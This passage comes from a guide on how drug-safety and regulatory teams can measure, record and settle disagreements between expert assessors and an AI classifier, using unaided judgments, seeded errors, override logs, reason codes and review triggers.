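The main reason to let the expert answer first is what the team learns, because the evidence that it improves decisions is weak. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a language model's analysis either before or after making their own. Average scores were 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians using ordinary reference sources averaged 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group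 scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group. The AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, and an expert will usually do better by deferring to an AI that good.

Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, on cases that took more than ten minutes. This difference could also be due to chance, but when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, it rose to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

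The same trial showed that an expert's answer can also shape the AI's. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answer. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had not seen a physician's answer. If a team tells the AI what its expert thinks, agreement between the two therefore means very little. It's safer to run the AI separately, store its answer and hide it until the expert has finished.

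When the expert and the AI judge a report without influencing each other, two opinions are worth more than one. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that the most dangerous failures of people and AI working together are those where both are wrong at once, as when the person defers to a wrong output. If an expert and an AI each miss 10% of serious reports, and their misses are unrelated, they both miss only 1% of them. If the expert always accepts the AI's answer, the team misses 10%. Real teams will usually fall between these two figures, because a vague report is hard for both.

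Parallel work takes slightly less of the expert's time than having the expert answer first, because the expert doesn't look at the AI's output when the two agree. But in those cases the expert never reads the AI's reasons, which might have revealed an error both had made.

### Does judging first cancel the time saved?

Managers may object that unaided judgments defeat the purpose of the tool. The objection has some merit, because on the figures above an expert who judges all 4,000 reports first and then compares answers spends 67 hours more than with no AI.

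Having the expert judge only a random sample unaided meets most of this objection. If the expert judges 400 reports unaided and sees the AI's label first on the other 3,600, the month's work takes 107 hours, and the team keeps 293 of the 333 hours it would save by always showing the label first. The team should expect about 20 disagreements among the 400, or 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.3% to 7.6%. In the log for the other reports, experts reject 3% of the AI's labels, just below that interval. This suggests that they are deferring to the AI, though the team would want another month or two of data before relying on it. A sample of 40 would contain only about two disagreements, too few to detect this difference.

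The software has to draw the sample, because experts who could pick their own cases would be tempted to pick the quick ones. It also has to hide the AI's label until the expert's answer is final. An expert will notice that the label is missing, though, and may take more care than usual. Experts who see the AI's labels all day may also start to label cases the way it does, so the answers they give without seeing its label are only partly independent of it.

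A sample can be enough to measure disagreement, but it does little to protect the cases outside it. Of the 60 reports that only the expert classified as serious, the sample would contain about six. The expert would see the other 54 with the AI's "non-serious" label already attached. If missing one such report could do great harm, as with a newly launched drug, the team should have the expert judge every report before seeing the AI's label.

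McLaughlin and Spiess propose another approach, in which the algorithm withholds its recommendation when it is uncertain. The expert then judges borderline cases without seeing a recommendation that would have added little information. But borderline cases aren't typical, so the disagreement rate among them can't replace the rate from a random sample.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Unaided judgments show what the expert thinks without the AI, but not whether the expert would notice a wrong label among the 3,600 reports where the AI goes first. That is hard to find out when the AI is good, because it makes few errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI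 answer, which is too few to show much about which errors reviewers miss.

Rare errors are also harder to catch, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of them, and the miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common. The researchers had told the students the proportion in advance, so the students weren't misinformed about it.

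Adding reviewers didn't help at that prevalence. A majority vote missed even more cancerous cells than a single student did, because wrong answers were more common on those cells and a vote amplifies the more common answer. The students were not specialists and were not checking an AI, so the 51.1% figure shouldn't be applied to a drug-safety team. The effect probably runs in the same direction there, though, because it also appears in radiology and airport baggage screening.

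### Seeded errors

A team can directly measure how many errors its reviewers catch by placing outputs it knows to be wrong, called seeded errors, among the test cases.

Suppose the team seeds 40 errors and its reviewers catch 28, or 70%. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3/40, about 0.072. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 14 points and a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 84%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives 55% to 82%. The reviewers might therefore be missing anything from about a fifth of the errors to nearly half. The team would need about 320 seeds to narrow the margin to five points. The calculation also assumes that the 40 results are independent. If one tired reviewer accounts for ten of the 12 misses, the 70% is an average that doesn't describe any individual reviewer.

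The catch rate can help estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. If they caught 70 real errors in the same period, a 70% catch rate implies that there were about 100 and that they missed about 30. With the Wilson interval, the number missed could be from about 15 to 58. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to catch as the seeds. A seed that labels a fatal reaction non-serious is too easy to catch. Past errors that a reviewer missed and someone found later make better seeds.

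The test set also needs correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all 40 seeds. It should contain many more correct outputs than wrong ones, because frequent errors make people more alert. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a crowdsourcing platform for labelling medical images, where workers received feedback on known-answer images mixed into their work. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images when half of the known-answer images were cancerous than when a fifth were, even though a fifth of the other images were cancerous in both cases. Seeding with feedback may therefore be good training, but a team that seeds heavily will measure reviewers who are more alert than they are in their normal work.

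The worst outcome would be a seeded error that affects a real decision. Lee and colleagues considered it unethical to show deliberately worse scores for real applicants, so they used two models of similar accuracy. A drug-safety team should likewise never falsify the AI's output on a live report, because any seeded error that reviewers missed would become a real misclassification.

The simplest safeguard is to run the test in a separate copy of the system, using closed or fictional reports. Reviewers may try harder if they know it's a test, so some teams will want seeds in the daily queue. Those teams need stricter controls:

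- Each seed carries a hidden tag, and the software blocks any tagged report from reaching the safety database, a regulator or the AI's training data.
- Someone who does not review cases keeps the list of seeds, and tells the reviewer about each one as soon as the reviewer has answered.
- At the end of each day that person accounts for every seed, and if one is missing, nothing from that queue goes out until it turns up.
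- Staff know that the team uses seeds, but not when.

If the software can't enforce the block, the seeds belong in the separate copy.

### Finding what the AI left out

An expert reviewing a draft may not notice what it leaves out, because nothing on the page marks the omission. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts, based on earlier research on automation bias, that a clinician is unlikely to recover a finding the AI has omitted. The paper did not measure this, but reviewers who miss errors on the page seem unlikely to be better at noticing missing facts.

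The reviewer therefore needs a list of required elements that someone has written without the AI, before anyone opens the draft. Part of the list comes from the rules and states what every document of that type must contain. This part would have exposed the missing process validation at Purolea. The team can write it once and reuse it until the rules change.

How to get an independent judgment depends on the case. Before reading the AI's summary of 300 adverse-event reports, a colleague could search the database for deaths, liver failure and any other outcome the summary must mention. The reviewer then looks for each item in the summary and notes the page. If the summary omits the only case of liver failure, the team can record the omission as a disagreement.

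If the same AI entered the data, the search won't find events that the AI missed during data entry, so somebody has to check a random share of the summaries against the original reports. A second AI model could draw up the list more cheaply, but it may miss the same events, and the team shouldn't treat it as independent until they have checked whether it does.

Seeded errors can also be omissions. The team deletes one required element from a copy of a finished document, gives some reviewers the draft with the list of required elements and others only the draft, and counts how many in each group notice the omission. If the list makes no difference, either the reviewers are ticking it without checking the draft, or the omission was so obvious that they didn't need the list to notice it.

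## Recording the disagreement and settling the case

When an expert and the AI classify a report differently, the team has days to decide what to do with it, but finding out which classification was right may take months. The team therefore needs a way to settle the case now and a record that will still make sense when the right answer is known.

### One completed record

One of the 60 reports that only the expert classified as serious in the invented example concerns a 58-year-old man who fainted two days after starting a new blood-pressure drug. The team receives the report through a web form on 7 September 2026. According to the form, he attended the emergency department and has since gone home. The second page of an attached scanned hospital letter shows that staff kept him under observation from 22.40 until 9.15 the next morning. The expert reads both documents and classifies the report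 as serious. The AI, which receives only the text of the form, classifies the report as non-serious.

Inpatient hospitalisation makes a reaction serious under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in effect since March 2026. It is less obvious whether a night in an emergency department counts. The UK guidance for trials, *Clinical trials for medicines*, counts admission to an emergency department for observation as hospitalisation, usually with at least one overnight stay. We assume here that the team's procedure uses the same definition for marketed drugs.

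| Field | Entry | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this report serious? | Comparing answers to the same question |
| Input and source versions | Web form, version 1 (AI and expert); hospital letter, 2 pages (expert only) | Seeing what each had to go on |
| Model and prompt version | Classifier 3.2, prompt 14 | Linking a run of conflicts to an update |
| AI output and stated confidence | Non-serious, 0.91 | Testing whether confident answers are more often right |
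| Expert's answer, and whether it came first | Serious, 9 September, 10.14, before seeing the AI's answer | Separating independent judgments from reactions to the AI |
| Reason code | AI lacked information | Counting causes |
| Free text | "Letter p. 2: observed overnight. Letter not in AI input." | Checking the code against the facts |
| Final decision | Serious; urgent report due by 22 September | Knowing what the team did, whoever was right |
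| Decider | A. Novak, senior assessor, on the evidence | Knowing whom to ask |
| Time of decision | 9 September, 15.30 | Measuring how long conflicts hold up cases |
| Later outcome | Empty (team wrote to the hospital on 10 September) | Finding out who was right |

Software can fill in most of this. The expert supplies an answer, a code and one line of text.

The entry for sources explains the whole conflict. The AI missed a hospital stay because an intake step drops attachments. Without the entry, someone who opened the case in March would see only that the AI had missed the stay, and might spend weeks investigating the classifier.

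Some of these details cannot be recovered later unless the system records them at the time. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 user discussion on the European Commission's Futurium website, Royce Priem made this point about what a clinician saw on the screen and whether the clinician could still intervene. This is only a forum comment, but the reasoning is sound. The team should store the model's original output, because running the model again six months later may produce a different answer, even if the provider hasn't changed it.

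A team can use a model's stated confidence to compare cases handled by one version, but should be wary of using it to compare versions. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format for recording work that people and AI agents share, and they treat confidence as a number the model reports about itself. They do not claim that 0.91 from one model means the same as 0.91 from another.

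The record should also offer "cannot tell" as a choice for experts who decide that a report contains too little information to judge. Without it, an expert has to guess or leave the field blank, and a blank field looks the same as a case nobody opened.

Drug-safety files contain health data, which is a reason not to copy whole documents into a log that nobody can alter. Shahid and colleagues suggest storing a reference to the document and a hash, a short code computed from the document's contents that changes if anyone edits it. The team can then prove which version the expert read while keeping the document under the usual access and deletion rules.

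### Why accepted answers belong in the log

An override log alone isn't enough to calculate a rate, because it omits the number of cases in which an override was possible. Suppose the experts reject 120 of the AI's labels in a month with 4,000 reports, and 150 in the next month with 6,000 reports. The rejection rate fell from 3% to 2.5%, so the higher count doesn't show that the AI is getting worse. Comparing counts between two products, two assessors or two versions of the model can mislead for the same reason.

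Accepted answers may also hide mistakes that the expert and the AI both made. To check a sample of agreed cases, the team needs the same fields for them as for disputed cases, except the reason code and free text. The software can save these fields without input from the expert.

But an acceptance is weak evidence that the AI was right. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations without really evaluating them. In any single case, her acceptance looks the same as that of a colleague who checked the patient's blood results first. The difference can be seen only if the log contains all her answers, which is another reason to keep acceptances in it.

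### Five reasons for an override

Singh and colleagues developed their framework at Altitude, a company whose AI makes recommendations to clinicians treating long-term illnesses. They argue that an override carries information about the recommendation, the clinician or the workplace, and that it is useful to ask which. Software designers have often treated overrides as failures to be reduced. Singh and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They distinguish five types of override. The regulatory cases in the table are invented.

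| Type | In the clinic | In a regulatory team |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The patient has stopped taking a medicine, but the chart doesn't show it | The reporter told the assessor by phone about a second drug, but the AI saw only the form |
| Difference of judgment | An experienced doctor won't start a heart-failure drug because the patient's potassium is high | The AI blames the drug for a rash because of the timing; the assessor, with the same file, gives more weight to the patient's allergies |
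| Workflow | The clinician agrees, but has no time to counsel the patient until next week | The assessor agrees that the file needs a liver test result, but the laboratory is closed until Monday |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The AI assigns a factory change to the annual report, but the company has promised the FDA advance notice of any change at that site |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient to a specialist | A new assessor has never judged a heart-rhythm case and passes it to a cardiologist |

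The same action can fit several types of override. An assessor who passes a report to a cardiologist may be following a rule, doubting the AI or doubting themselves. Singh and colleagues don't expect experts to label their own overrides reliably, so they propose to infer the type from what the expert did instead of following the AI, the expert's past overrides, and what the expert's colleagues did in similar cases. They would also use any reason the expert gave, which they call a direct but noisy label. Their classifier would return a probability for each type.

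A drug-safety team with 200 disagreements a month has too little data for most of that. It can still use reason codes if it treats them as the expert's account of the override, which may be incomplete or wrong.

Evidence for the framework is limited. It came from one company's deployment, and Singh and colleagues were still testing its predictions when they published it. They also warn that the categories may overlap in practice. For now, the framework is most useful as a checklist of explanations that a team might otherwise overlook.

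One of those explanations, that experts doubt their own skill, is easy to miss. In an example by Singh and colleagues, 35 of 50 doctors decline to start a recommended heart-failure drug for this reason, even though the recommendation is sound. The number of overrides is therefore not a reliable measure of whether the AI was right, and a model that learned to treat them as evidence that the AI was wrong would stop recommending the drug.

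The five types also leave a gap for regulatory work. They have no separate place for an AI that misreads a document or invents a source. By their definitions this would probably count as a difference of judgment, since the AI and the expert had the same information, but an assessor who rejects a study that doesn't exist isn't exercising judgment in the ordinary sense. A regulatory team would do better with a code for it. The following list adds one, and is short enough to fit on a screen:

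- The AI lacked information that I had
- The AI misread or invented something
- Same facts, different judgment
- A rule or procedure requires another answer
- I agree, but we can't do it now
- I want a colleague to look at this
- Other (please explain)

The sixth code covers gaps in the expert's capability. Few people will tick a box that reads "I lack the skill", so the code describes what the expert wants to happen next.

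### Edits that keep the decision and edits that replace it

Reason codes suit labels. For a draft, the record must also separate edits of wording from edits of substance.

Shahid and colleagues propose a format in which the record of an edit contains the original draft, the exact changes, the result, the reviewer, the reason and the time. The record can also state whether the edit preserved the draft's intent, with "yes" meaning that the reviewer expressed the same decision better and "no" meaning that the reviewer replaced it with a different one.

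Edits to wording and edits to conclusions call for different fixes. Suppose an AI drafts 500 case summaries in a month and assessors edit 200 of them. If 190 of the edits only improve the wording, the tool's conclusions are acceptable but badly written, and better style instructions may be enough. If 80 of the edits change the conclusion about causality, assessors have rejected the tool's conclusion in 16% of all summaries.

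Users of the format must decide for themselves what counts as preserving the intent. A workable test for a drug-safety team is whether the edit changes a coded field, a deadline or a claim that a regulator might rely on. Software can check the coded fields, but a person has to judge the prose. The length of the edit is a poor guide, because changing "severe headache" to "serious headache" replaces one word and may look stylistic, but can turn a routine report into an urgent one.

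CHAP is a version 0.2 draft from a company, Brightbeam AI, and a team can borrow the distinction without adopting the rest. An electronic signature establishes who approved a document, but Shahid and colleagues say the protocol doesn't protect against a person who approves without reading. They also caution against assuming an override is correct, since the reviewer may have been rushed, biased or following a bad local habit.

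### Settling the case when nobody knows who is right

A company can't delay a required report because its expert and its software disagree. For marketed drugs, the European Medicines Agency's guideline requires urgent reports within 15 calendar days of "day zero". In clinical trials, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) has seven days to report a fatal or life-threatening reaction, counted from when it has the minimum information for a report.

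The written procedure should therefore name, by role, who decides each kind of question, with a deputy to cover holidays. Familiarity with the question matters more than seniority. Under the UK trial guidance, for example, a nurse who prescribes and judges causality as part of the job may judge it in a trial, but if this isn't part of an investigator's regular duties, a doctor or dentist on the team should do it.

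If the decider can't reach a view in time, a default has to apply. Drug-safety rules contain several defaults for uncertain cases. Under the UK guidance, an event is serious if there is doubt about whether the patient's stay counts as hospitalisation. If nobody can obtain the investigator's view on causality despite every effort, the sponsor treats a serious event as related to the drug. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, companies treat a reaction as unexpected when they can't tell whether the product's label covers it. These defaults all make a report more likely to reach the regulator, and treating a report as serious while its seriousness is in dispute would be consistent with them.

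The invented team might have a second expert read the report by day 3. If the two experts differed, the decider would rule by day 7. If there were still no decision on day 10, the team would treat the report as serious by default, which would leave five days to prepare and send it. A fatal case in a trial would have to go through the same steps in about three days. A type of question in CHAP would suit the last step, because it has a fixed set of answers, a deadline, and a default that applies if nobody replies.

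The report doesn't have to be complete either. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), the EU's law on clinical trials, lets a sponsor send an incomplete first report when necessary to meet the deadline, and complete it afterwards. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has eight more days to complete the report. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) lists similar duties for makers of medical devices, including reporting uncertain incidents on time and sending incomplete reports where necessary.

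The record must show whether a default settled the case. Suppose the expert classified a report as serious, the AI didn't, and the deadline arrived before anyone could resolve the disagreement. The final decision will be "serious" by default. Anyone who later compares final decisions with the AI's labels will count that report as an AI error, although nobody determined whether the AI was wrong.

Defaults suit questions where one mistake is clearly worse than the other. For example, a factory can hold a batch overnight at modest cost. But if an AI recommends withdrawing a medicine that is in short supply, and the expert disagrees, patients may suffer whichever is wrong. Neither option is the cautious one, so the case should go straight to someone with the authority to weigh the two harms. So should any case in which the expert has chosen "cannot tell" and a wrong answer would have grave consequences.

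### The precedent from clinical trials

Drug safety has long had a rule for settling disagreements between two assessors whose views both deserve weight. In a trial, the investigator is the health professional who runs it at a particular site and usually judges whether the drug may have caused an event. The sponsor then makes its own assessment, with more data but also an interest in the drug's success.

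*Annex III Safety Reporting*, part of the EU regulation on trials, states that the investigator's assessment "shall not be downgraded by the sponsor". If the sponsor disagrees, the report must include both opinions. The UK guidance repeats the rule with "should" instead of "shall". So if the investigator suspects the drug and the sponsor doesn't, the sponsor can explain its doubts to the regulator but can't drop the case because of them.

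US practice gives the sponsor more say than the investigator. According to Prometrika's *Final FDA Guidance Documents on Safety Reporting*, a commercial firm's blog post, the sponsor's assessment decides whether a case goes to the FDA as an urgent report, because the sponsor has more information. The older international guideline, ICH E2A, recommends reporting if either the sponsor or the investigator suspects that the drug caused the event. The FDA finalised its own guidance, *Sponsor Responsibilities*, in December 2025.

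According to WCG's *FDA IND Safety Reporting Guidance*, a sponsor has 15 days to send the FDA an urgent report once it determines that the event meets the criteria. A sponsor could delay the deadline by leaving a disagreement open, so the record should show when each person reached a view.

The ban on downgrading protects the judgment of a clinician close to the patient from a company with a commercial interest. An AI that labels reports has no contact with the patient, so its classifications don't warrant the same protection. If the invented team applied the ban strictly to the AI, it would have to treat as serious all 140 reports that only the AI classified that way, however unreliable the AI was. Regulators would then also have to read the needless urgent reports.

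A softer version keeps most of the benefit. If only the expert considers a report serious, the team treats it as serious at once. If only the AI does, the expert may overrule it, but only after a second expert has read the report and agreed. The second expert shouldn't see either answer before judging. At six minutes each, second readings of the 140 reports would take the team 14 hours a month. The votes on cancerous cells in Epping and colleagues' data suggest that a majority vote giving the AI an equal say would be a poor substitute.

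The other half of the precedent, keeping both opinions, applies easily to disagreements between AI and experts. According to the UK guidance, the international format for electronic case reports has room for several causality assessments made by different methods. None of these rules requires a company to send the AI's opinion to a regulator, and an opinion from an untested tool might only confuse the reader. Internally, though, the company should record the final decision alongside both original answers, without overwriting them.

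### Formal dissent at the FDA

Sometimes the disagreement is between an expert and a manager who has adopted the AI's answer. Regulators had procedures for scientific disputes among staff long before they had AI tools, and the FDA's published rules include some of its procedures.

Under 21 CFR 10.70, the file on a significant FDA decision must show important differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. An employee who works on the matter may add a signed and dated memorandum of their own views, which must address the issues and avoid intemperate language. Once the memorandum is complete, nobody may alter or remove it, and any revisions must go in a new document. Under section 10.75, the employee can then ask a supervisor to review the decision. The supervisor must base the review on what is in the file, so an expert who didn't record their objection has little to support an appeal.

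The agency also has a process for disputes that supervisors can't settle. Its best-known use was in 2016, over eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, intended to approve it. Ellis Unger, a senior official involved in the review, thought the evidence was inadequate and appealed her decision. A board chaired by the acting chief scientist examined the dispute, and the commissioner, Robert Califf, let Woodcock's decision stand. The FDA approved the drug that September and published both sides' arguments, so outsiders can still read the dissenters' objections.

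That appeal took about two months, far too long for a report due in 15 days. A team that handles thousands of reports should reserve formal dissent for questions that affect many cases, such as a manager's instruction to accept the AI's label whenever its confidence exceeds 0.9. The FDA's rules also concern employees' views, and an AI is not an employee. If a decision were based partly on the AI's output, the general duty to document the basis for the decision would arguably require the output to be in the file, but an agency would be safer stating this explicitly.

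### What goes wrong with the records

Experts often fill in their reasons late. An assessor might override the AI on Monday and explain why on Friday, after the hospital has confirmed the admission, with an explanation that fits the outcome. In the Futurium discussion, Mototsugu Shiraki warned that "clinical judgment" can justify almost any result in retrospect. The system should lock the original reason before the outcome is known and accept later comments only as new, dated entries, much as the FDA's rule does for memoranda. A reason written at the time may still be a rationalisation, but the expert wrote it without knowing the outcome.

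The code list can fail even when every form is complete. If "other" is the most common code, probably either the list doesn't match the work or experts are choosing "other" because it is the quickest way past the screen. Reading 50 of the free-text explanations will usually show which. If 15 of them mention missing attachments, that cause needs its own code. If most contain only a full stop or "see file", the experts are filling in the box just to move on. Some people will also pick whichever code comes first, which the team can test for by reversing the order for half its assessors for a month.

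Long forms make all of this worse. Singh and colleagues recommend answers that take one or two clicks, because even ten seconds of extra input is intolerable to a clinician handling dozens of recommendations an hour. Ten seconds on each of 4,000 reports adds up to 11 hours a month. A two-minute form for only the 200 disagreements would take less than seven hours in total, but assessors could avoid filling it in by agreeing with the AI.

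The team can reduce that temptation by making the two choices take about the same effort. Accepting or rejecting takes one click, and choosing a code takes another. The expert writes a line of text only when replacing the decision in a case where a mistake could do real harm. The software can also prompt for a short reason on a random 5% of acceptances. That would be 190 of the 3,800 agreed cases, roughly as many as the disagreements, so experts couldn't avoid giving reasons by accepting every recommendation.

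Some companies will be tempted not to record these disagreements for fear of lawsuits. Opposing lawyers may obtain the records, and a file in which an expert wrote "serious" while the company reported "non-serious" could look terrible in court. But without the records, a company would also lose the evidence that its decision was reasonable at the time. A company should take legal advice before it starts recording and train staff to write facts about the case instead of opinions about colleagues. It should also tell them truthfully who can read the entries, without promising confidentiality that a court or an inspector could set aside.

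Experts may also worry, with some reason, about their own appraisals. Singh and colleagues describe a system with a dashboard that shows supervisors gaps in each clinician's capability. They intend the dashboard to direct training and support, but an assessor who expects the same figures to appear in an annual review has a motive to stop overriding the AI. The case record must name the person who made the decision, but routine statistics can leave names out, which removes part of that motive. Staff who raise concerns need stronger protection than this.

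The random sample of reports that experts judge unaided can show whether fear is affecting the data. If overrides fall from 3% to 1% in the month after a dashboard appears, while disagreement in the sample stays at 5%, the experts have probably stopped recording their disagreement.

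## Choosing which disagreements get deeper review

The invented team can settle a disputed case in minutes, but finding out why the AI and the expert differed takes longer. Somebody has to fetch the original documents, check what the AI received, ask the hospital for missing facts and get other experts to read the file. If that takes two hours a case, the month's 200 disagreements would take 400 hours, as long as the expert would need to judge all 4,000 reports without AI. Researchers who study overrides face the same problem on a larger scale. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals whose prescribing software issued 4.4 million alerts. Clinicians overrode 95% of them, and the researchers assessed 307 alerts in detail.

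Suppose the team has 40 hours a month, enough for 20 full reviews. Before the month's cases arrive, it should write down how it will choose which 20 to review. Otherwise, a manager who likes the tool will tend to pick cases where the expert was wrong, an assessor who dislikes it will tend to pick cases where the tool was wrong, and the findings will depend mostly on who chose the cases.

*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how England's hospital regulator published its thresholds before rating hospital trusts (the organisations that run public hospitals) on cases of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection. A trust "underachieved" if its count was more than one standard deviation above its target and "failed" at three. CIOMS likewise wants companies to define their performance measures and acceptance criteria before they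 use a drug-safety tool. A team can still change its triggers, the conditions that send a case to deeper review, but it should do so on fixed dates and keep the old version.

### Triggers for a single case

The most obvious trigger for deeper review is the risk of serious harm if the answer the team acted on is wrong, whether it came from the AI or an expert. The threshold has to be high, such as a possible death or lasting injury, because almost any wrong answer in drug safety does some harm.

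The second is that the AI rated the matter more dangerous than the expert did. If the expert's rating prevails, the report leaves the urgent queue and probably nobody looks at it again. Mistakenly overrating the danger sends a needless urgent report to the regulator, where someone may notice the mistake.

A third trigger for deeper review is an AI citation to a document the expert has not seen. The expert may have decided without relevant evidence, and should read the document before anyone calls the conflict a difference of judgment. If the document does not exist, the tool may have cited it in other drafts that nobody disputed. Whoever runs the tool needs to hear about an invented source the same day, however minor the case.

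Conflicts where both sides were confident also deserve attention. On a yes-or-no question, one side was confident and wrong, so reviewers are likely to find a specific fault. When both were unsure, reviewers will often find only that the report was vague. The usual practice, by contrast, is to check the AI's least confident outputs. An example policy by Shahid and colleagues requires full review of outputs with a confidence below 0.70 and a spot check of those below 0.85. Above that, people review only a sample or nothing, unless the task is critical. That is reasonable for outputs nobody has disputed yet, but once an expert has disagreed, a high confidence such as 0.91 is a reason to review the output.

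Disagreements about new products or new rules trigger deeper review because neither the AI nor the expert has handled many cases involving them, and because the same dispute may recur hundreds of times. CIOMS suggests heavy human review when a tool is first deployed and less as evidence of good performance builds up. The same reasoning applies when an established tool is used on an unfamiliar drug.

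The last trigger is a decision that is hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a medicine. Most deeper reviews can wait until the team has settled the case, but this one has to finish before the company acts.

### A scoring table

A team can combine the triggers by giving each one points. The weights below are a starting point and are not based on research. A case with five or more points gets a full review. A case with two to four points gets a short check, in which a second expert reads the file. A case with fewer than two points gets neither, unless it is randomly selected.

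| Trigger | Points | Fainting | Dark urine | Tablet coating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm if the chosen answer is wrong | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| AI rated the matter more dangerous than the expert did | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AI cited a source the expert has not seen, or one that does not exist | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Decision hard to reverse | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both sides confident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New product or rule | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
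| **Total** | **11** | **1** | **7** | **4** |

The first case is the man who fainted and spent a night under observation. The team treated the report as serious. If that was wrong, it lost a few hours and sent an urgent report it didn't need to send. The drug was new to him but has been on the market for years. The case scores one point, because both sides were sure. (The record of the case has a field for the AI's confidence but none for the expert's, so the team would have to add a box for "sure" or "unsure".)

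In the second case, a woman reports dark urine and tiredness three weeks after starting a drug launched in June. The AI classifies the report as serious because these can be signs of liver injury. The expert sees no hospital stay or blood test in the report and classifies it as non-serious. If the expert is wrong, a warning about a new drug may come late. The case scores seven points, so it gets a full review.

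The third case comes from manufacturing. A company wants to change the supplier of a tablet coating. The AI classifies the change as needing the FDA's approval first and cites a guideline the expert has never opened. The expert hesitantly favors listing the change in the annual report. The company won't switch suppliers until spring, so it can still reverse the decision. The case scores four points, and a second expert reads the guideline.

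All 140 reports that only the AI classified as serious score at least two points when the expert overrules the AI, so they get a short check, which is the second reading the team's procedure already requires. If more than 20 cases qualify for a full review in a month, the team reviews the highest-scoring cases first, breaks ties at random and records which cases it left out. Shahid and colleagues recommend storing each routing decision with the inputs, the policy and the reason, so that anyone can later see why a case did or didn't get a review.

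Such a table can miss widespread problems. The fainting case scored one point, but its cause, an intake step that drops attachments, could affect hundreds of reports. The team will find that cause only by looking across cases.

### Checking that the score works

A score can look sensible but have no predictive value. The Care Quality Commission, England's hospital regulator, used a tool called Intelligent Monitoring that gave each hospital trust zero, one or two points on about 150 indicators and added them up. In *Intelligent Monitoring?*, Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016) compared the scores with the results of 103 later inspections. Inspectors found poor performance in 39 of the 50 inspections of trusts in the high-risk bands (78%) and in 43 of the 53 in the low-risk bands (81%). The regulator would have done about as well by choosing trusts at random. Griffiths and colleagues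 note that an earlier, more complex tool had shown early signs of success, so this result is a reason to test scores rather than abandon them.

They could test this one only because the regulator had committed to inspecting every trust whatever its score. A team that reviews only high-scoring disagreements won't learn what it missed among the others. The earlier regulator that Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe inspected the trusts it thought riskiest and also a random share. The invented team could do the same by using five of its 20 monthly reviews for randomly chosen disagreements below the threshold. After a year it could compare about 60 of these with 180 high-scoring disagreements. If it had acted on the wrong answer about equally often in both groups, it would need to change the points.

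The random draw also makes the threshold less arbitrary. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe a Cambridge hospital that dropped from three stars to two because four too few of its 417 junior doctors had signed up to a deal on working hours. A case with four points may be as important as one with five, and the draw gives it some chance of a full review.

### Patterns across many cases

Some faults show up only when the team counts overrides across cases. Shahid and colleagues suggest grouping them by model version, type of task, reviewer's role and reason for the override. A drug-safety team would add product, language and site.

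| Pattern | Example | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The overall rate jumps | 5% of reports last month, 7% this month | A model update, a new assessor, or a wave of unusual reports after a news story |
| Conflicts cluster | Most involve one product, language, site or model version | The AI handles that group badly, or its reports are vaguer |
| One reviewer is far from the others | 9% of labels rejected, against 3% for colleagues | Worse judgment, better judgment, or harder cases |
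| One reason code keeps returning | "AI lacked information" 30 times in a month | A single fault upstream, such as missing attachments |
| The rate is near zero | No rejections in 200 reports | A very good AI, or a reviewer who has stopped reading |

The team doesn't need statistics to spot a repeated reason code. It can start a review when five cases in one month have the same code and a similar explanation. That rule would catch the missing attachments.

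A team should be careful about singling out the reviewer who overrides recommendations most often. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs that can be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. The 25 prescribers with the most overrides rejected 95.0% of these alerts, compared with 78.9% for the other overriders. The study's reviewers judged 289 overrides and found only 29.4% appropriate, but the heaviest overriders did only slightly worse than the rest, so most of the problem lay in how prescribers in general treated these alerts.

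*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered only the 62 primary care providers who most often overrode warnings about drug interactions. The researchers drew eight overrides at random from each provider and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. The design is worth copying because a random draw prevents anyone from picking a colleague's worst cases. But eight cases are too few to judge one person. If five of a provider's eight overrides were appropriate, the 95% confidence interval for that provider's true rate would run from about 31% to 86%.

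### How large a jump is large enough

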